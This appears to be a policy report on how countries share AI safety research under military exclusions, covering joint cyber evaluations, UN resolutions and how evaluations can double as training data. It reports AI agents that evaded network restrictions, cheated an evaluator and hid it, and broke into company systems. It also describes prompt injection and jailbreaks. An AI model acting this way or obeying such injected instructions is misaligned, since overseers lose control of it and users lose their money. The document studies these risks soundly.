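# Sharing AI Safety Research Internationally While Excluding Military AI

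## What is shared when countries share AI safety research?

AI safety research is technical work on finding, measuring and reducing the harm that AI systems can do, whether people misuse them or they behave in ways their developers did not intend. Several governments now run safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks, and these institutes share results, methods and software across borders. Most of the agreements behind this exchange have a military exclusion, which is a clause or settled practice that limits their scope to civil AI. But a good deal of safety research is useful to armed forces even when it is classed as civil.

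Two safety institutes might want to compare how well a model breaks into test networks, under an agreement that excludes military AI. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes an attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps, and a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one attempt out of ten. The most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps, with their safeguards switched off so that the testers could measure their full ability.

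The target in that test is a company network with no active defenders. An officer planning cyber operations would still want the result, because 28.5 steps out of 32 is also an estimate of how far an American model could carry an attack on its own. Whether a military exclusion covers such a test depends on what the institutes share and on whether "military" refers to the subject of the research, its recipient or its use.

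### The kinds of safety work

The network test is a dangerous-capability evaluation, a test of whether an AI model can do something that could cause serious harm. Testers give the model tasks and measure how far it gets.

Red-teaming means attacking a system, with permission, to find its weaknesses before others do. One common attack hides an instruction, such as to send the user's money to a stranger, in a file that the model will read during a harmless task. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used attacks like this to test AI agents, which are models that plan and act through software tools. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) points out that a successful attack proves less than it seems to, because red-teaming exercises end as soon as harmful content appears and the write-ups rarely compare that content with what a motivated person could get from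 an ordinary web search.

Interpretability is research that explains a model's behaviour by studying its internal workings. For example, a researcher might look for a pattern of internal activity that appears when the model gives a false answer to a question it can answer correctly.

Alignment training changes a model so that it behaves as its developers intend. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training shifts the model towards the kind they prefer. A model that does what people ask is safer, and it is also a better product, as Guest and Williams (2024) observe in *Topics for track IIs*, a brief on unofficial talks between Americans and Chinese. When work meant to make AI systems safer also makes them more capable, the gain is called a capability spillover. Guest and Williams suspect there has been one from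 interpretability too, where work motivated by safety seems to have helped developers build models that handle longer texts.

Verification means checking, by technical means, that a claim about an AI system or its hardware is true. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes it from evaluation. Finding out what data a model was trained on is evaluation, while confirming or refuting a developer's claim that it trained a particular model on a particular dataset is verification. Engineers often use the word more narrowly. In Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), it means showing that a system meets its specification. Diplomats discussing how to verify an agreement need the wider sense, which also covers claims about where a data centre is and what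 chips it holds.

### What can change hands

Sharing research on any of these subjects can mean providing a finding, a written method, a software tool, test tasks and data, or access to a model. A government can provide one of these and withhold the others.

A finding is a result, such as the 28.5 steps. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' text of the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) commits nine governments and nine companies to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standard format, but it doesn't define "non-sensitive". Some findings plainly qualify, such as one from a joint test of agents by safety institutes from several countries. According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, doubling the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) a model could process per attempt, from 2.5 million to 5 million, produced almost no extra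 successes. This helps others decide how to run a test and reveals nothing about any developer's best model. Other findings reveal more than their owners intend. Guest and Williams point out that when a developer mentions that it has started to red-team for a particular danger, listeners may conclude, rightly or wrongly, that its models are getting close to that danger.

A written method includes the details needed to repeat the work, such as how many attempts to allow, how much randomness to permit in the answers, and how to score a partial success. For cyber and other dangerous tasks, it may also include elicitation, meaning the techniques testers use to get the best performance from a model. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of instructing a model to "think step by step". This improved results on many tasks, and some developers have since built it into their models' standing instructions.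 Anyone who has an elicitation technique can use it, so a method can be more sensitive than the finding it produced.

Software tools are the programs that run tests and analyse results. UK AISI's Inspect and Singapore's Project Moonshot (unrelated to the Chinese company Moonshot AI) are general frameworks into which testers load their own tasks. Bucknall and colleagues judge that such frameworks probably expose no sensitive information. The tasks may expose it, because they contain the specific knowledge.

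For the cyber part of the joint test, Seah and colleagues used two public task sets: Cybench, with 40 professional-level hacking puzzles, and Intercode, with 79 tasks. Their version of Cybench came from code that CAISI had published, although their list of participants does not include the United States. Once a government has published something, other countries can use it without asking. UK AISI and CAISI used private task sets as well as public ones when they tested Kimi K3. One non-military reason to keep tasks private is that if they get into a model's training data, the model's score rises and becomes a poor measure of its ability.

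Access to a model is the last of the five, and governments have treated it separately from the other four. In October 2026 the Trump administration dropped a request that developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not give new models to UK AISI before release, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), which relayed a Telegraph report. The reported request covered only the models. A tester may get the public version of a model or the same model with its safeguards off, and only the second shows what the model could do for an attacker who had removed them. Seah and colleagues avoided the question of access in their cyber tests by choosing two open-source models.

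### Two meanings of dual-use

People who work on these exchanges often call AI "dual-use", a term they use in two senses. Guest and Williams include both in their definition, which says that a dual-use system can serve civilian and military ends and, more broadly, beneficial and harmful ones. Many technologies are dual-use in both senses. For example, a drug-discovery model can propose both medicines and chemical weapons. This overlap is probably why the difference gets so little attention.

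The meanings lead to different classifications of some work. Suppose a civilian institute tests whether a model gives a novice real help in producing a dangerous pathogen, with the aim of protecting the public from criminals. The test is civil in the civil-military sense, but its subject is a weapon, and in the wrong hands a detailed record of where novices got stuck and which answers helped them continue would be a guide to making one. A program that schedules repairs for an army's lorries, by contrast, is clearly military, but sharing it with a neighbouring country would endanger hardly anyone.

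An exclusion based on the civil-military distinction therefore allows the pathogen test and blocks the lorry program. This is a significant problem because tests that concern weapons are near the centre of the civil research agenda. The Singapore Consensus had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including people from UK AISI, Anthropic, Alibaba and Huawei who took part as individuals. The list of priorities in the version Singapore AISI published includes harder tests of AI's offensive cyber abilities and "uplift studies", which measure how much a model adds to what a would-be attacker could already do. Protective and harmful uses are even closer in cyber security, where finding a flaw in a program is the first step towards either fixing or exploiting it. UK AISI calls AI cyber capabilities dual-use because they pose security challenges and can also greatly improve defence.

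### Coordination and collaboration

How much an exclusion matters also depends on what governments are doing together. Bucknall and colleagues use "coordination" for parties that acknowledge shared views, or agree to pursue common goals independently and in parallel. They use "collaboration" for parties that pursue a shared goal jointly, and "cooperation" for both. Their example of coordination is the Seoul Ministerial Statement of 2024, in which ministers from 27 countries and the European Union affirmed a shared intent to guide AI towards good uses. Their example of collaboration is joint testing by the American and British institutes, which examined OpenAI's o1 model in late 2024, before its release.

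A military exclusion is easy to include in a statement like Seoul's, because no material is exchanged. In joint testing, somebody has to decide, file by file, what the partner may see. In the third joint exercise that Seah and colleagues report, for example, Britain, Australia and the European Union's AI Office ran the cyber tests. Institutes from Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped to analyse them, which meant going through transcripts of models trying to break into systems.

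Many arrangements mix the two. The Paris signatories mostly promised to work towards common standards, which is coordination, but they also agreed to create a public repository that could hold red-teaming protocols, benchmarking tools and stress-test results. In October 2026, Britain and Canada renewed a partnership under which they will regularly share knowledge of evaluation methods and advanced models' capabilities, and explore coordinated evaluations. Sensitive reporting, however, is to go through "appropriate Five Eyes channels", according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). The Five Eyes are the intelligence partnership of those two countries with the United States, Australia and New Zealand.

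### Where an exclusion can attach

A government can exclude military AI by restricting which research it shares, who receives it, or how it is later used. Universities already make similar checks. Bucknall and colleagues describe national guidance under which academics check whether anyone could misuse the knowledge a project produces, whether their foreign partners have military links, and whether those partners are on sanctions lists. They add that few of these checks are specific to any one technology.

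Whether the network test can be shared depends on whether the exclusion applies to the subject, the recipient or later use. If it applies to the subject, the test can probably be shared, because the simulated network belongs to a company. A test on a simulated air-defence network could not be shared, though a model might use many of the same techniques against it. If the exclusion applies to the recipient, the answer depends on who runs the partner institute. A civilian ministry may receive the attack tasks, while a defence laboratory may not receive even the ten fraud tasks that Kenya wrote for the joint exercise, which have no obvious military value. If the exclusion applies to later use, the partner may receive the material on the condition that it promises never to use it for a weapon or a military operation.

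Governments' main concern is later use, which is the hardest of the three to observe because the sender usually can't see who opens a copied file. The subject is easier to check, since an official can read the material before it is shared, but for the reasons above the subject often doesn't settle whether the material would help an army. Anyone can download from a public repository of the kind planned in Paris, so limits on the recipient or on later use have little effect there, and the only remaining check is to review the content before publication.

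### Why governments want both

Countries have reason to share safety research because none can manage some AI risks alone. A model released in one country can help a criminal in another, and an accident in any country can turn the public against AI worldwide. The Singapore Consensus compares AI developers to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for orders but work together on aviation safety. Cost and skill are also reasons to share. Few institutes have staff who can check a model's behaviour in Telugu, Kiswahili and Korean, but the participants in the joint exercise could cover all three together.

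Bucknall and colleagues list four risks of joint safety work between countries. It could advance what AI can do everywhere, help a rival catch up, give a hostile partner the chance to plant a backdoor in shared software, or expose secrets about other sensitive technology. For instance, a study of how AI might attack a country's power grid may require knowing how that grid works. Excluding military AI lets a government sign an agreement without opening its armed forces' systems to foreign researchers, but the civil work still carries all four risks.

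Limiting an agreement to civil technology also has a drawback, because it would have ruled out one of Bucknall and colleagues' examples of rivals sharing safety technology. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of Permissive Action Links, devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. Both sides gained from a lower chance of accidental war, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets.

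## How do AI agreements word their military exclusions?

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two AI bodies through resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who write an annual report on the technology's opportunities, risks and impacts. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting where governments, companies and researchers discuss AI policy and hear the Panel's findings. One clause limits the resolution and the work of both bodies to "the non-military domain" and rules out any reference to AI for "military purposes".

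The clause is in the preamble, and the twelve numbered paragraphs that contain the Assembly's decisions don't mention military AI. Preambles of UN resolutions usually give background, so a Panel member who wanted to write about armed drones could argue that the clause isn't an instruction. In its first report, however, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) quotes the clause as an explicit limit on its activities and leaves out military applications and autonomous weapons.

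The resolution doesn't define "military domain" or "military purposes", and a system could fall under one term but not the other. A chatbot that answers soldiers' questions about their pensions is arguably in the military domain, but it serves the same purpose as any other employer's pension chatbot. A model that a private firm trains to find targets for a foreign army has a military purpose, even though the firm is a civilian business. Intelligence agencies are also an uncertain case, because many are civilian bodies whose work resembles an army's.

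An exclusion can restrict the subject of research, who receives it or how it is later used. The UN clause restricts only the subject. The Panel publishes its reports, so any military can read them. The clause also does not restrict who writes them. Candidates for the Panel must disclose financial, professional and personal interests that could affect their impartiality. The resolution bars UN employees from membership and allows no more than two members of the same nationality or affiliation. A professor with a defence contract might have to declare it but could still serve.

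### How the UN clause hardened

Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations, according to *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). The exclusion became stricter from one draft to the next. In the second draft of the UN General Assembly's *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning*, "non-military" appeared only in a description of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 UN agreement that called for the Panel and the Dialogue. The draft said the Compact's commitments were "to be undertaken in the non-military domain" but put no such limit on the new bodies. A Panel created on those terms could have argued that the Compact's limit didn't apply to it.

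The UN General Assembly's third draft moved the limit to the resolution itself, which "focuses on" AI in the non-military domain and "does not touch the development or use" of AI for military purposes. "Focuses on" is loose, because a report that focuses on civil AI can still contain a chapter on how armies use civil models. The fourth draft replaced it with "limited to" and extended the limit to the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue. The final resolution kept this wording almost unchanged.

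Negotiators also replaced the third draft's "does not touch the development or use" with "do not refer to". The earlier wording covered only development and use, which arguably left the Panel free to discuss how armies test or buy AI. The final clause excludes the whole subject. Read literally, it would stop the Panel from mentioning that armies use AI, but the Panel has to mention military applications to explain that it isn't covering them.

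While the exclusion became stricter, the Panel gained powers. The third draft allowed it to set up working groups, consult outside experts and update the Assembly up to twice a year instead of once. Governments may have accepted a more active Panel in exchange for keeping it away from their armed forces, but the drafts don't record which government asked for which change. Other parts of the text were getting weaker at the same time. The third draft provided for a further resolution on AI governance, the fourth for a negotiated declaration, and the final text only for consultations on "common understandings". The stricter military clause may have been part of this broader weakening.

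### The mirror-image exclusion

Eight months earlier, the UN General Assembly had addressed military AI in resolution 79/239, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2024). That resolution covers AI capabilities "applied in the military domain" and "does not cover artificial intelligence in the civilian domain". Each resolution excludes the other's subject, so on paper the two cover all AI without overlapping.

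Resolution 79/239 is the more specific of the two. It mentions weapons, other means and methods of warfare, and systems that support military operations, which could include a program that plans supply routes. It also lists the stages it covers, from "pre-design" through evaluation, testing and procurement to decommissioning, so safety testing of a military system clearly falls within it.

The list of stages is hard to apply when civilians develop a technology and armies adopt it later. Once a defence ministry buys a commercial model, the model is a capability applied in the military domain, and its life cycle includes the months or years in which a company designed and tested it for civilian customers. The resolution does not specify whether that period counts. Counting it would bring much ordinary safety testing under the military resolution retroactively, while excluding it would mean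 that the "whole life cycle" begins at the purchase, when it is too late to change most of the design.

### Three cases

Whether a test counts as military depends on who ran it and why. British and American civil institutes tested how far Kimi K3 could carry an attack on a company network. Because a civil institute runs such a test to inform developers and the public, the Panel may discuss the result, and resolution 79/239 doesn't apply. If a military cyber command ran the same test on the same model, the Panel could not discuss the result and the resolution would apply, even though the finding would be identical.

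An interpretability tool can move from civil to military use without changing. A university might publish a program that detects when a model's answer conflicts with its internal information, and a defence ministry might then use it to check a targeting system. The Panel could still describe the program, because it would still have civil uses, but couldn't report on the ministry's work. Resolution 79/239 would cover the ministry's check, since evaluation is one of the listed stages. Neither resolution would affect the university, which wouldn't need permission to publish and wouldn't have to be told who was using the program.

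A general-purpose model licensed to a defence ministry is the hardest of these cases, since a schoolteacher and a military planner may use the same model. The model has no single purpose, so the Panel may study the model but not the ministry's use of it. This division weakens civil safety. If the planner notices that the model conceals its mistakes during long tasks, that matters to the teacher too. But the Panel can't examine the evidence because it comes from a military use, even if the ministry reported it, which is unlikely.

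Neither resolution restricts how armies may later use the results of civilian research. Resolution 79/325 limits the work of two bodies but places no obligations on people who read it. One of the Dialogue's listed topics is the development of open-source software, open data and open AI models, which armies can also download. Resolution 79/239 encourages responsible military application of AI, wherever the technology came from. So a government that wants to keep shared test tasks away from a partner's army has to write that condition into its agreement with the partner.

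### How the Panel has used its mandate

The Panel's July 2026 report treats cyberattacks and biological weapons differently, and it goes into some detail on cyberattacks. It describes a model that found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let a remote attacker crash a machine by sending it two malformed packets. In another example, a model used publicly known flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to write reliable attack programs that gave an ordinary user full control of the system. The report also cites CyberGym, a set of 1,507 tasks in which an AI agent has to reproduce a known weakness in real software. The best models succeeded on 83.1% of them in 2026, up from 22.6% a year earlier.

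All of this would interest a military cyber unit. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes a "central dual-use tension" in AI for cyber security. The panel's report mostly doesn't distinguish criminal attackers from state ones, and its statement of scope has no special rule for cyber.

The Panel has a special rule for chemical and biological risks, which it considers outside its mandate "to the extent that they concern" the military domain. This leaves misuse by "non-State actors", such as terrorist groups. The Panel lists such misuse among the subjects on which there is too little evidence for confident conclusions. Studies show that AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop and deploy engineered biological agents, but the Panel can't say how large the danger is or under what conditions it could lead to a deliberate pandemic.

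In biology, the Panel's military exclusion depends on who might misuse the technology. The Panel may assess how much a model helps a terrorist grow a pathogen, but not how much it helps a state weapons programme. The laboratory evidence for the two overlaps heavily, because a virus grows the same way whoever grows it. The rule probably most affects research on skilled users, since state programmes employ trained specialists and much of the public debate about terrorism concerns novices.

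An accident in the summer of 2026 didn't fit this way of sorting cases, because nobody had intended an attack. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a brief that the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published that September, describes AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing on cyber security tasks. Between May and July, with no human directing the individual steps, the agents got around network restrictions, exchanged messages between test runs that were supposed to be separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, and broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

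In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the press release for the brief, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI said researchers had long named three conditions that together could lead to loss of control: a goal that conflicts with what people intended, the ability to pursue it, and surroundings that allow it. The Panel found all three in this incident. It added that a local failure could spread across national borders, and suggested that keeping AI safe may be turning into a question of "collective security", and not only of how companies govern themselves.

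"Collective security" is a loaded term at the UN. It means that states treat a threat to one of them as the concern of all, and the Security Council is mainly responsible for it. The same press release repeats that the Panel's mandate is non-military. The two statements are compatible because the incident involved only companies, but a government whose network the agents had entered might at first have mistaken the intrusion for a foreign operation. Investigators had to find out where the agents came from before they could classify the event as civil.

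The brief notes that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to recognise every emerging pattern, though it makes no recommendations. This is a reason to pool reports, but the Panel's mandate would exclude those from armed forces.

The other large scientific assessment of AI defines its scope by type of technology. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) reviews the capabilities, emerging risks and safety of general-purpose AI systems. The countries that attended the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley, in Britain, commissioned the series. Yoshua Bengio chairs the report and also co-chairs the UN Panel. This scope avoids some of the difficulty with the licensed model, since a general-purpose model is still general-purpose when a defence ministry buys it. A program built only to steer a missile would fall outside the scope, whoever owned it, because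 it has a single task.

### The military track

Governments discuss military AI in separate meetings. The oldest are those of a group of government experts that has met since 2017 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The group discusses lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without human intervention once activated.

The experts also disagree about scope. Bruun and colleagues report that China, Israel, Russia and the United States were among the few states that insisted in 2025 on keeping the word "lethal", which is in the group's mandate. Most states wanted to delete it, arguing that whether a weapon kills depends on how someone uses it, and that the word could exempt weapons that injure people or damage property. "Military purposes" in the civil resolution has the same weakness, because negotiators have applied it to a technology although it too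 describes a use.

Resolution 79/239 opened a wider discussion of military AI other than autonomous weapons. Under the resolution, the UN Secretary-General collected governments' views and published a report in June 2025. Only 31 member states made submissions, compared with 73 in a similar exercise on autonomous weapons the year before. Bruun and colleagues conclude that governments' positions on the broader subject are probably less developed.

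In December 2025 the Assembly followed up with resolution 80/58, which scheduled three days of informal talks in Geneva for June 2026, open to all states, researchers, companies and civil society.

Two other initiatives began outside the UN. The Netherlands and South Korea started the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, known as REAIM, in 2023. The United States led a political declaration on responsible military use of AI and autonomy, issued that November. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, points out that neither is universal but credits both with moving the debate beyond autonomous weapons. According to Guterres's report, some contributors worried that initiatives outside the UN could fragment the discussion.

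Much of what governments asked for in that report would be familiar to a civil safety researcher. They wanted guardrails, clear limits on what a system may be used for, less bias, and systems whose decisions people can explain and trace. They also listed "loss of human control" among the main dangers. In the military discussion, this phrase mostly refers to machines taking over decisions about the use of force. The Panel's September brief instead defines it as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. These are different problems, but a military agent that ignored an order to stop would be an example of both.

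Military users exchange safety knowledge too. Resolution 79/239 calls on states to voluntarily share good practices and lessons learned with developing countries so that they can apply military AI responsibly. A country could therefore receive advice on testing AI systems through both the civil and military tracks, from different officials and with no arrangement for comparing the two sets of advice.

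Guterres's report on military AI mentions the Bletchley Declaration, which came out of the 2023 safety summit, and China's Global AI Governance Initiative, both civil documents. The civil Panel has less freedom to draw on military documents, because its activities must not "refer to" military AI.

Some of the people involved see the separation as a problem. *Responsible by Design*, the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies' account of a UN event, summarises remarks by Michael Horowitz of the University of Pennsylvania. He served on the commission that wrote a report for the REAIM process, and he praised it for bridging the gap between civilian conversations about AI safety and military conversations about applications.

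### What falls between the tracks

The most developed criticism of separating civilian from military AI is *Addressing the Risks that Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security* (Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink, 2025), a report from a joint project of SIPRI and the UN's disarmament office. It argues that civilian AI can undermine peace and security, directly or indirectly, and sorts the risks by cause. People can misuse AI, for example for cyberattacks or to develop weapons. It can cause accidents when people use it as intended. Its spread can also change relations between states, even without misuse or accidents. For instance, a company that releases a highly capable model for anyone to download could affect how countries compete in military technology.

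One of their examples of misuse comes from the Slovak election of 2023. In the last days before the vote, when parties are not supposed to discuss the election in the media, a fake audio recording appeared online in which the pro-European candidate seemed to discuss rigging the result. He lost to a candidate friendlier to Russia. Researchers still debate whether the recording decided the outcome, and nobody has firmly established that Russia was involved. If a foreign government made it, that government would have used a civilian tool to advance its strategy, without using its armed forces. Resolution 79/239 would be hard to apply to such a case. The Panel could examine it as a threat to elections, but would have to stop if the evidence pointed to a military unit.

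Boulanin and colleagues found that the exclusion had an effect beyond its wording. Because military use was out of scope in the talks on the Global Digital Compact, diplomats largely avoided the question of how someone could turn civil AI into a weapon. The meetings on autonomous weapons and the REAIM summits kept to AI developed for military use, so they didn't cover the question either. The Panel has since interpreted its own mandate more broadly, as the cyber pages of its July report show, so a good part of the gap came from diplomats' caution.

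Their definition of misuse covers people who use a technology in a way its creators didn't intend and would find harmful. A developer that licenses its model to a defence ministry intends the use, so the definition excludes it, though the model's faults could matter more in a command post than anywhere else. The remaining risks are accidents and wider effects on relations between states, which are the kinds researchers find hardest to attribute to a single product.

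Boulanin and colleagues' main remedy is for developers to look early for possible harms, including ones they don't usually consider, and to reduce them before release. This remedy doesn't depend on where the line between civil and military AI is drawn. They don't think companies will do this consistently on their own, and they recommend that international organisations coordinate better and help states pool resources for testing AI systems. Pooled testing would raise the same problem as the cyber evaluation, whose results are useful to armies even when every participant is a civilian.

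Cyber security has at least one more forum, the UN's Global Mechanism on ICTs, which deals with the security of information and communications technology. The United Nations' *Navigating the Challenges of AI in Cyberspace* describes a roundtable on AI that France and the Paris Peace Forum held around the mechanism's first substantive plenary. The organisers started from the view that states have to understand a fast-moving threat while using the same models for their own defence.

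A defender of the exclusion can reply that governments would not have accepted a scientific panel with a wider scope, and the voting record gives this some support. The Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 by consensus, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*. Three months later it voted on resolution 80/58, which did little more than arrange three days of informal talks on military AI. The result was 167 in favour and 5 against, with 5 abstentions, according to Bruun and colleagues. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi voted against. Governments that objected to three days of talks would probably not have joined a consensus to let a standing panel study their military systems.

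The same vote also weakens the reply. The Assembly doesn't need consensus, and 167 states voted for a discussion of military AI over American and Russian objections, so a majority could perhaps have created a panel with a military mandate. But that panel would have had no right to inspect anyone's weapons, and the governments with the most to disclose would have voted against it. The present Panel has members from the United States, China, Russia, Iran and Israel, who serve in a personal capacity. They would find it much harder to agree on an assessment of their countries' armed forces than on how quickly AI agents are improving.

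Positions on military AI can also change quickly. The United States voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons in 2024 and against its successor in 2025, a change that Bruun and colleagues attribute partly to the new administration. The Assembly can reconsider the Panel's terms in 2027, when it reviews the Global Digital Compact. The second draft of resolution 79/325 would have required a review of the Panel and the Dialogue, but under the final text, the Assembly "may" decide whether their terms of reference continue.

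## Which safety research would also help a military?

Governments that exclude military AI from an agreement still have to work out which civil safety research a foreign army could use. Bucknall and colleagues provide a starting point, although they were considering geopolitical rivals rather than armies. They rated four areas of research against four risks of joint safety work, including advancing the frontier of AI capabilities and giving a hostile partner an opportunity to do harm. The areas are verification, evaluation, protocols (written procedures, such as rules for reporting AI incidents) and infrastructure (the computers and software that safety researchers use).

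| Area | Advances the frontier | Advances a rival | Exposes secrets | Opening for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

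Protocols get the lowest rating in every column because they mostly codify what all the partners already know. Agreeing on a definition of an "AI incident", for example, doesn't help anyone build a better model. Partners can leave out topics that touch on national security, and they don't need access to each other's AI systems. Bucknall and colleagues do foresee political harm, since governments and companies have sometimes used standard-setting to advance their own interests at the expense of others.

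Verification adds little to anyone's abilities as long as the partners agree beforehand which facts to check. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over each other's territory, but only with sensors of an agreed resolution. Partners can avoid mathematical checks that could reveal properties of a model its developers didn't know about. Secrets are harder to protect, because an inspector who enters a data centre to count chips also sees its security systems, and designing a checking device for a chip may require detailed knowledge of the chip. A partner could also hide a backdoor in the verification mechanism and use it to fake compliance. Developing the mechanism in public, with rewards for outsiders who find flaws, would make that more difficult.

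Evaluations measure a system without improving it, so their direct effect on the frontier is small, though developers may adopt a hard test as a target. A rival could gain more, since it might learn elicitation techniques and use a numerical score to track its progress towards a dangerous capability. The rating for secrets is "moderate" because tests on cyberattacks or on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons contain specialist knowledge. Joint testing can also give a rival access to the model itself, but Bucknall and colleagues think abuse is unlikely to go completely unnoticed.

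Infrastructure has the highest risk ratings because it has so many uses. A computing cluster that researchers share for safety experiments can also train a harmful model, and a partner could tamper with shared software. Connecting the cluster to existing national facilities may reveal how those facilities work. But plenty of AI infrastructure already exists, so sharing more would probably help a rival only modestly, and partners on a shared system are more likely to notice what the others are doing.

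Twenty-two authors made these ratings by reasoning from examples. They did not measure the risks or try to estimate the benefits of cooperation in each area. The areas are also broad. "Evaluations", for example, covers both a test for biased answers and a test of whether a model helps with chemical weapons, and Bucknall and colleagues suggest that rivals concentrate on the less sensitive evaluations. The table has no separate rows for interpretability or alignment training.

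The ratings are also an imperfect guide to military value. One proposed protocol would set common standards for protecting a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine its behaviour. Such standards have a low risk rating in the table, but any army that runs its own models would want them.

### Evaluations as training material

An automatically scored test consists of a task, an environment in which the model can act, and a program that checks whether the model succeeded. A developer can use the same three parts to train a model, by letting it attempt each task many times, keeping the attempts the program accepts, and training it to produce more like them. *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security*, a 2025 commentary from the American research institute RAND, says that a test of how well a model can help with offensive cyber operations, for example,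 could also help train a model for them.

Zhuo, Wang and colleagues trained models in this way in *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025), using capture-the-flag challenges, which are security puzzles where the solver has to find a hidden piece of text. A program can score the answer because the text is either right or wrong. They turned 658 puzzles from a public teaching archive into working environments and collected successful attempts by two existing models. After limiting the number of attempts per puzzle and dropping very long ones, they used the remaining 486 attempts to train three sizes of Qwen3, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Success rates rose by up to 9.9 percentage points over strong baselines on three public benchmarks, and the largest model solved 31.9% of the tasks on a single attempt.

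The small number of examples is striking, but the trained model only matched models already available in 2025, and the best models of late 2026 are much stronger. The technique therefore looks more useful for catching up than for advancing the frontier. This fits the second column of Bucknall and colleagues' table better than the first, though that column's rating of "minimal to moderate" may be too low for tests that come with automatic scoring.

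Anyone who has the tasks from a safety test can train a model on them instead of testing with them. Two of Zhuo and colleagues' benchmarks, Cybench and InterCode, are the task sets that safety institutes used in their joint exercise on AI agents. The researchers didn't train on a safety institute's tests, and to keep the comparison fair they removed three puzzles from their training data that also appeared in the benchmarks.

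Some parts of an evaluation are more useful as training material than others. No one can train a model on the finding that American models completed an average of 28.5 steps of a simulated attack. Tasks that an expert has to grade by hand produce training data slowly. Worked solutions are especially useful. When Zhuo and colleagues gave their models solutions written by human players as hints, success rates rose by as much as 64% in relative terms. An institute that sends a partner expert solutions along with its test tasks is therefore sharing considerably more useful training material than the tasks alone.

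An army would gain the most from private tasks that resemble the systems it wants to attack. Public puzzles teach general skills, and every other army can download them.

### Red-teaming results

A red team's report lists weaknesses in a particular system, which the developer can fix and an attacker can try to exploit. Armies could use the report for either purpose, because they and their opponents both use commercial models.

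An intelligence service might use an AI agent to summarise thousands of foreign documents, and some of the writers might hide instructions in them to influence the summary. A civilian report on which agents obey hidden instructions would help the service choose and protect its agent. It would also help the writers decide whether hiding instructions was worth the effort.

Detailed test results are more useful to a military that wants to attack a model than overall scores are. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han et al., 2026) tested models against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. With one well-known jailbreak, 11 of 22 models refused every harmful request. When the results of three published jailbreaks were averaged, no model had a perfect score. A government that learns only the average can't tell which jailbreak works on which model, as it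 could from the full results.

The value of a red-teaming result also depends on how long the weakness it reveals lasts. A company that runs its model on its own servers can fix a flaw for all users at once. If the model is open, copies stay on other people's machines, and an army that downloaded one last year may still be using it. Public examples of armed forces using civilian red-teaming results are hard to find, as one would expect if armies keep such work secret, so the case for military value depends on what the results contain.

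### Interpretability and model design

A few findings from interpretability research have helped engineers design more efficient models. The best-known case begins with induction heads, which are components of the transformer, the design behind most language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for safety, explains them with the sequence A B C A B. The model should predict C, because C followed B the first time. One component marks each token with information about the token before it, and the induction head uses this to find what followed B earlier. Disabling induction heads made a small model worse at learning from examples in its prompt.

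*Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao et al., 2022) used this discovery to improve a rival to the transformer called a state space model. A transformer compares every token with every earlier one, so its computation grows with the square of the text's length. A state space model keeps a running summary instead, so its computation grows almost in proportion to the length, but these models were worse at language. To find out why, Fu and colleagues gave them two small exercises adapted from the research on induction heads. On one, which tests whether a model can recall what followed a special token, two earlier state space designs scored 35.6% and 6.8%, while a transformer scored 100%.

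Fu and colleagues concluded that state space models had trouble remembering particular tokens and comparing tokens across a text. They built a new component, H3, that could do both, and it also scored 100%. On ordinary text, H3 had a perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, of 21.0, compared with 20.6 for a transformer of similar size and 24.0 and 24.9 for the earlier state space designs. A hybrid of H3 and a little attention, the transformer's mechanism for comparing tokens, scored 19.6, better than the transformer. Larger hybrids generated text 2.4 times as fast as transformers.

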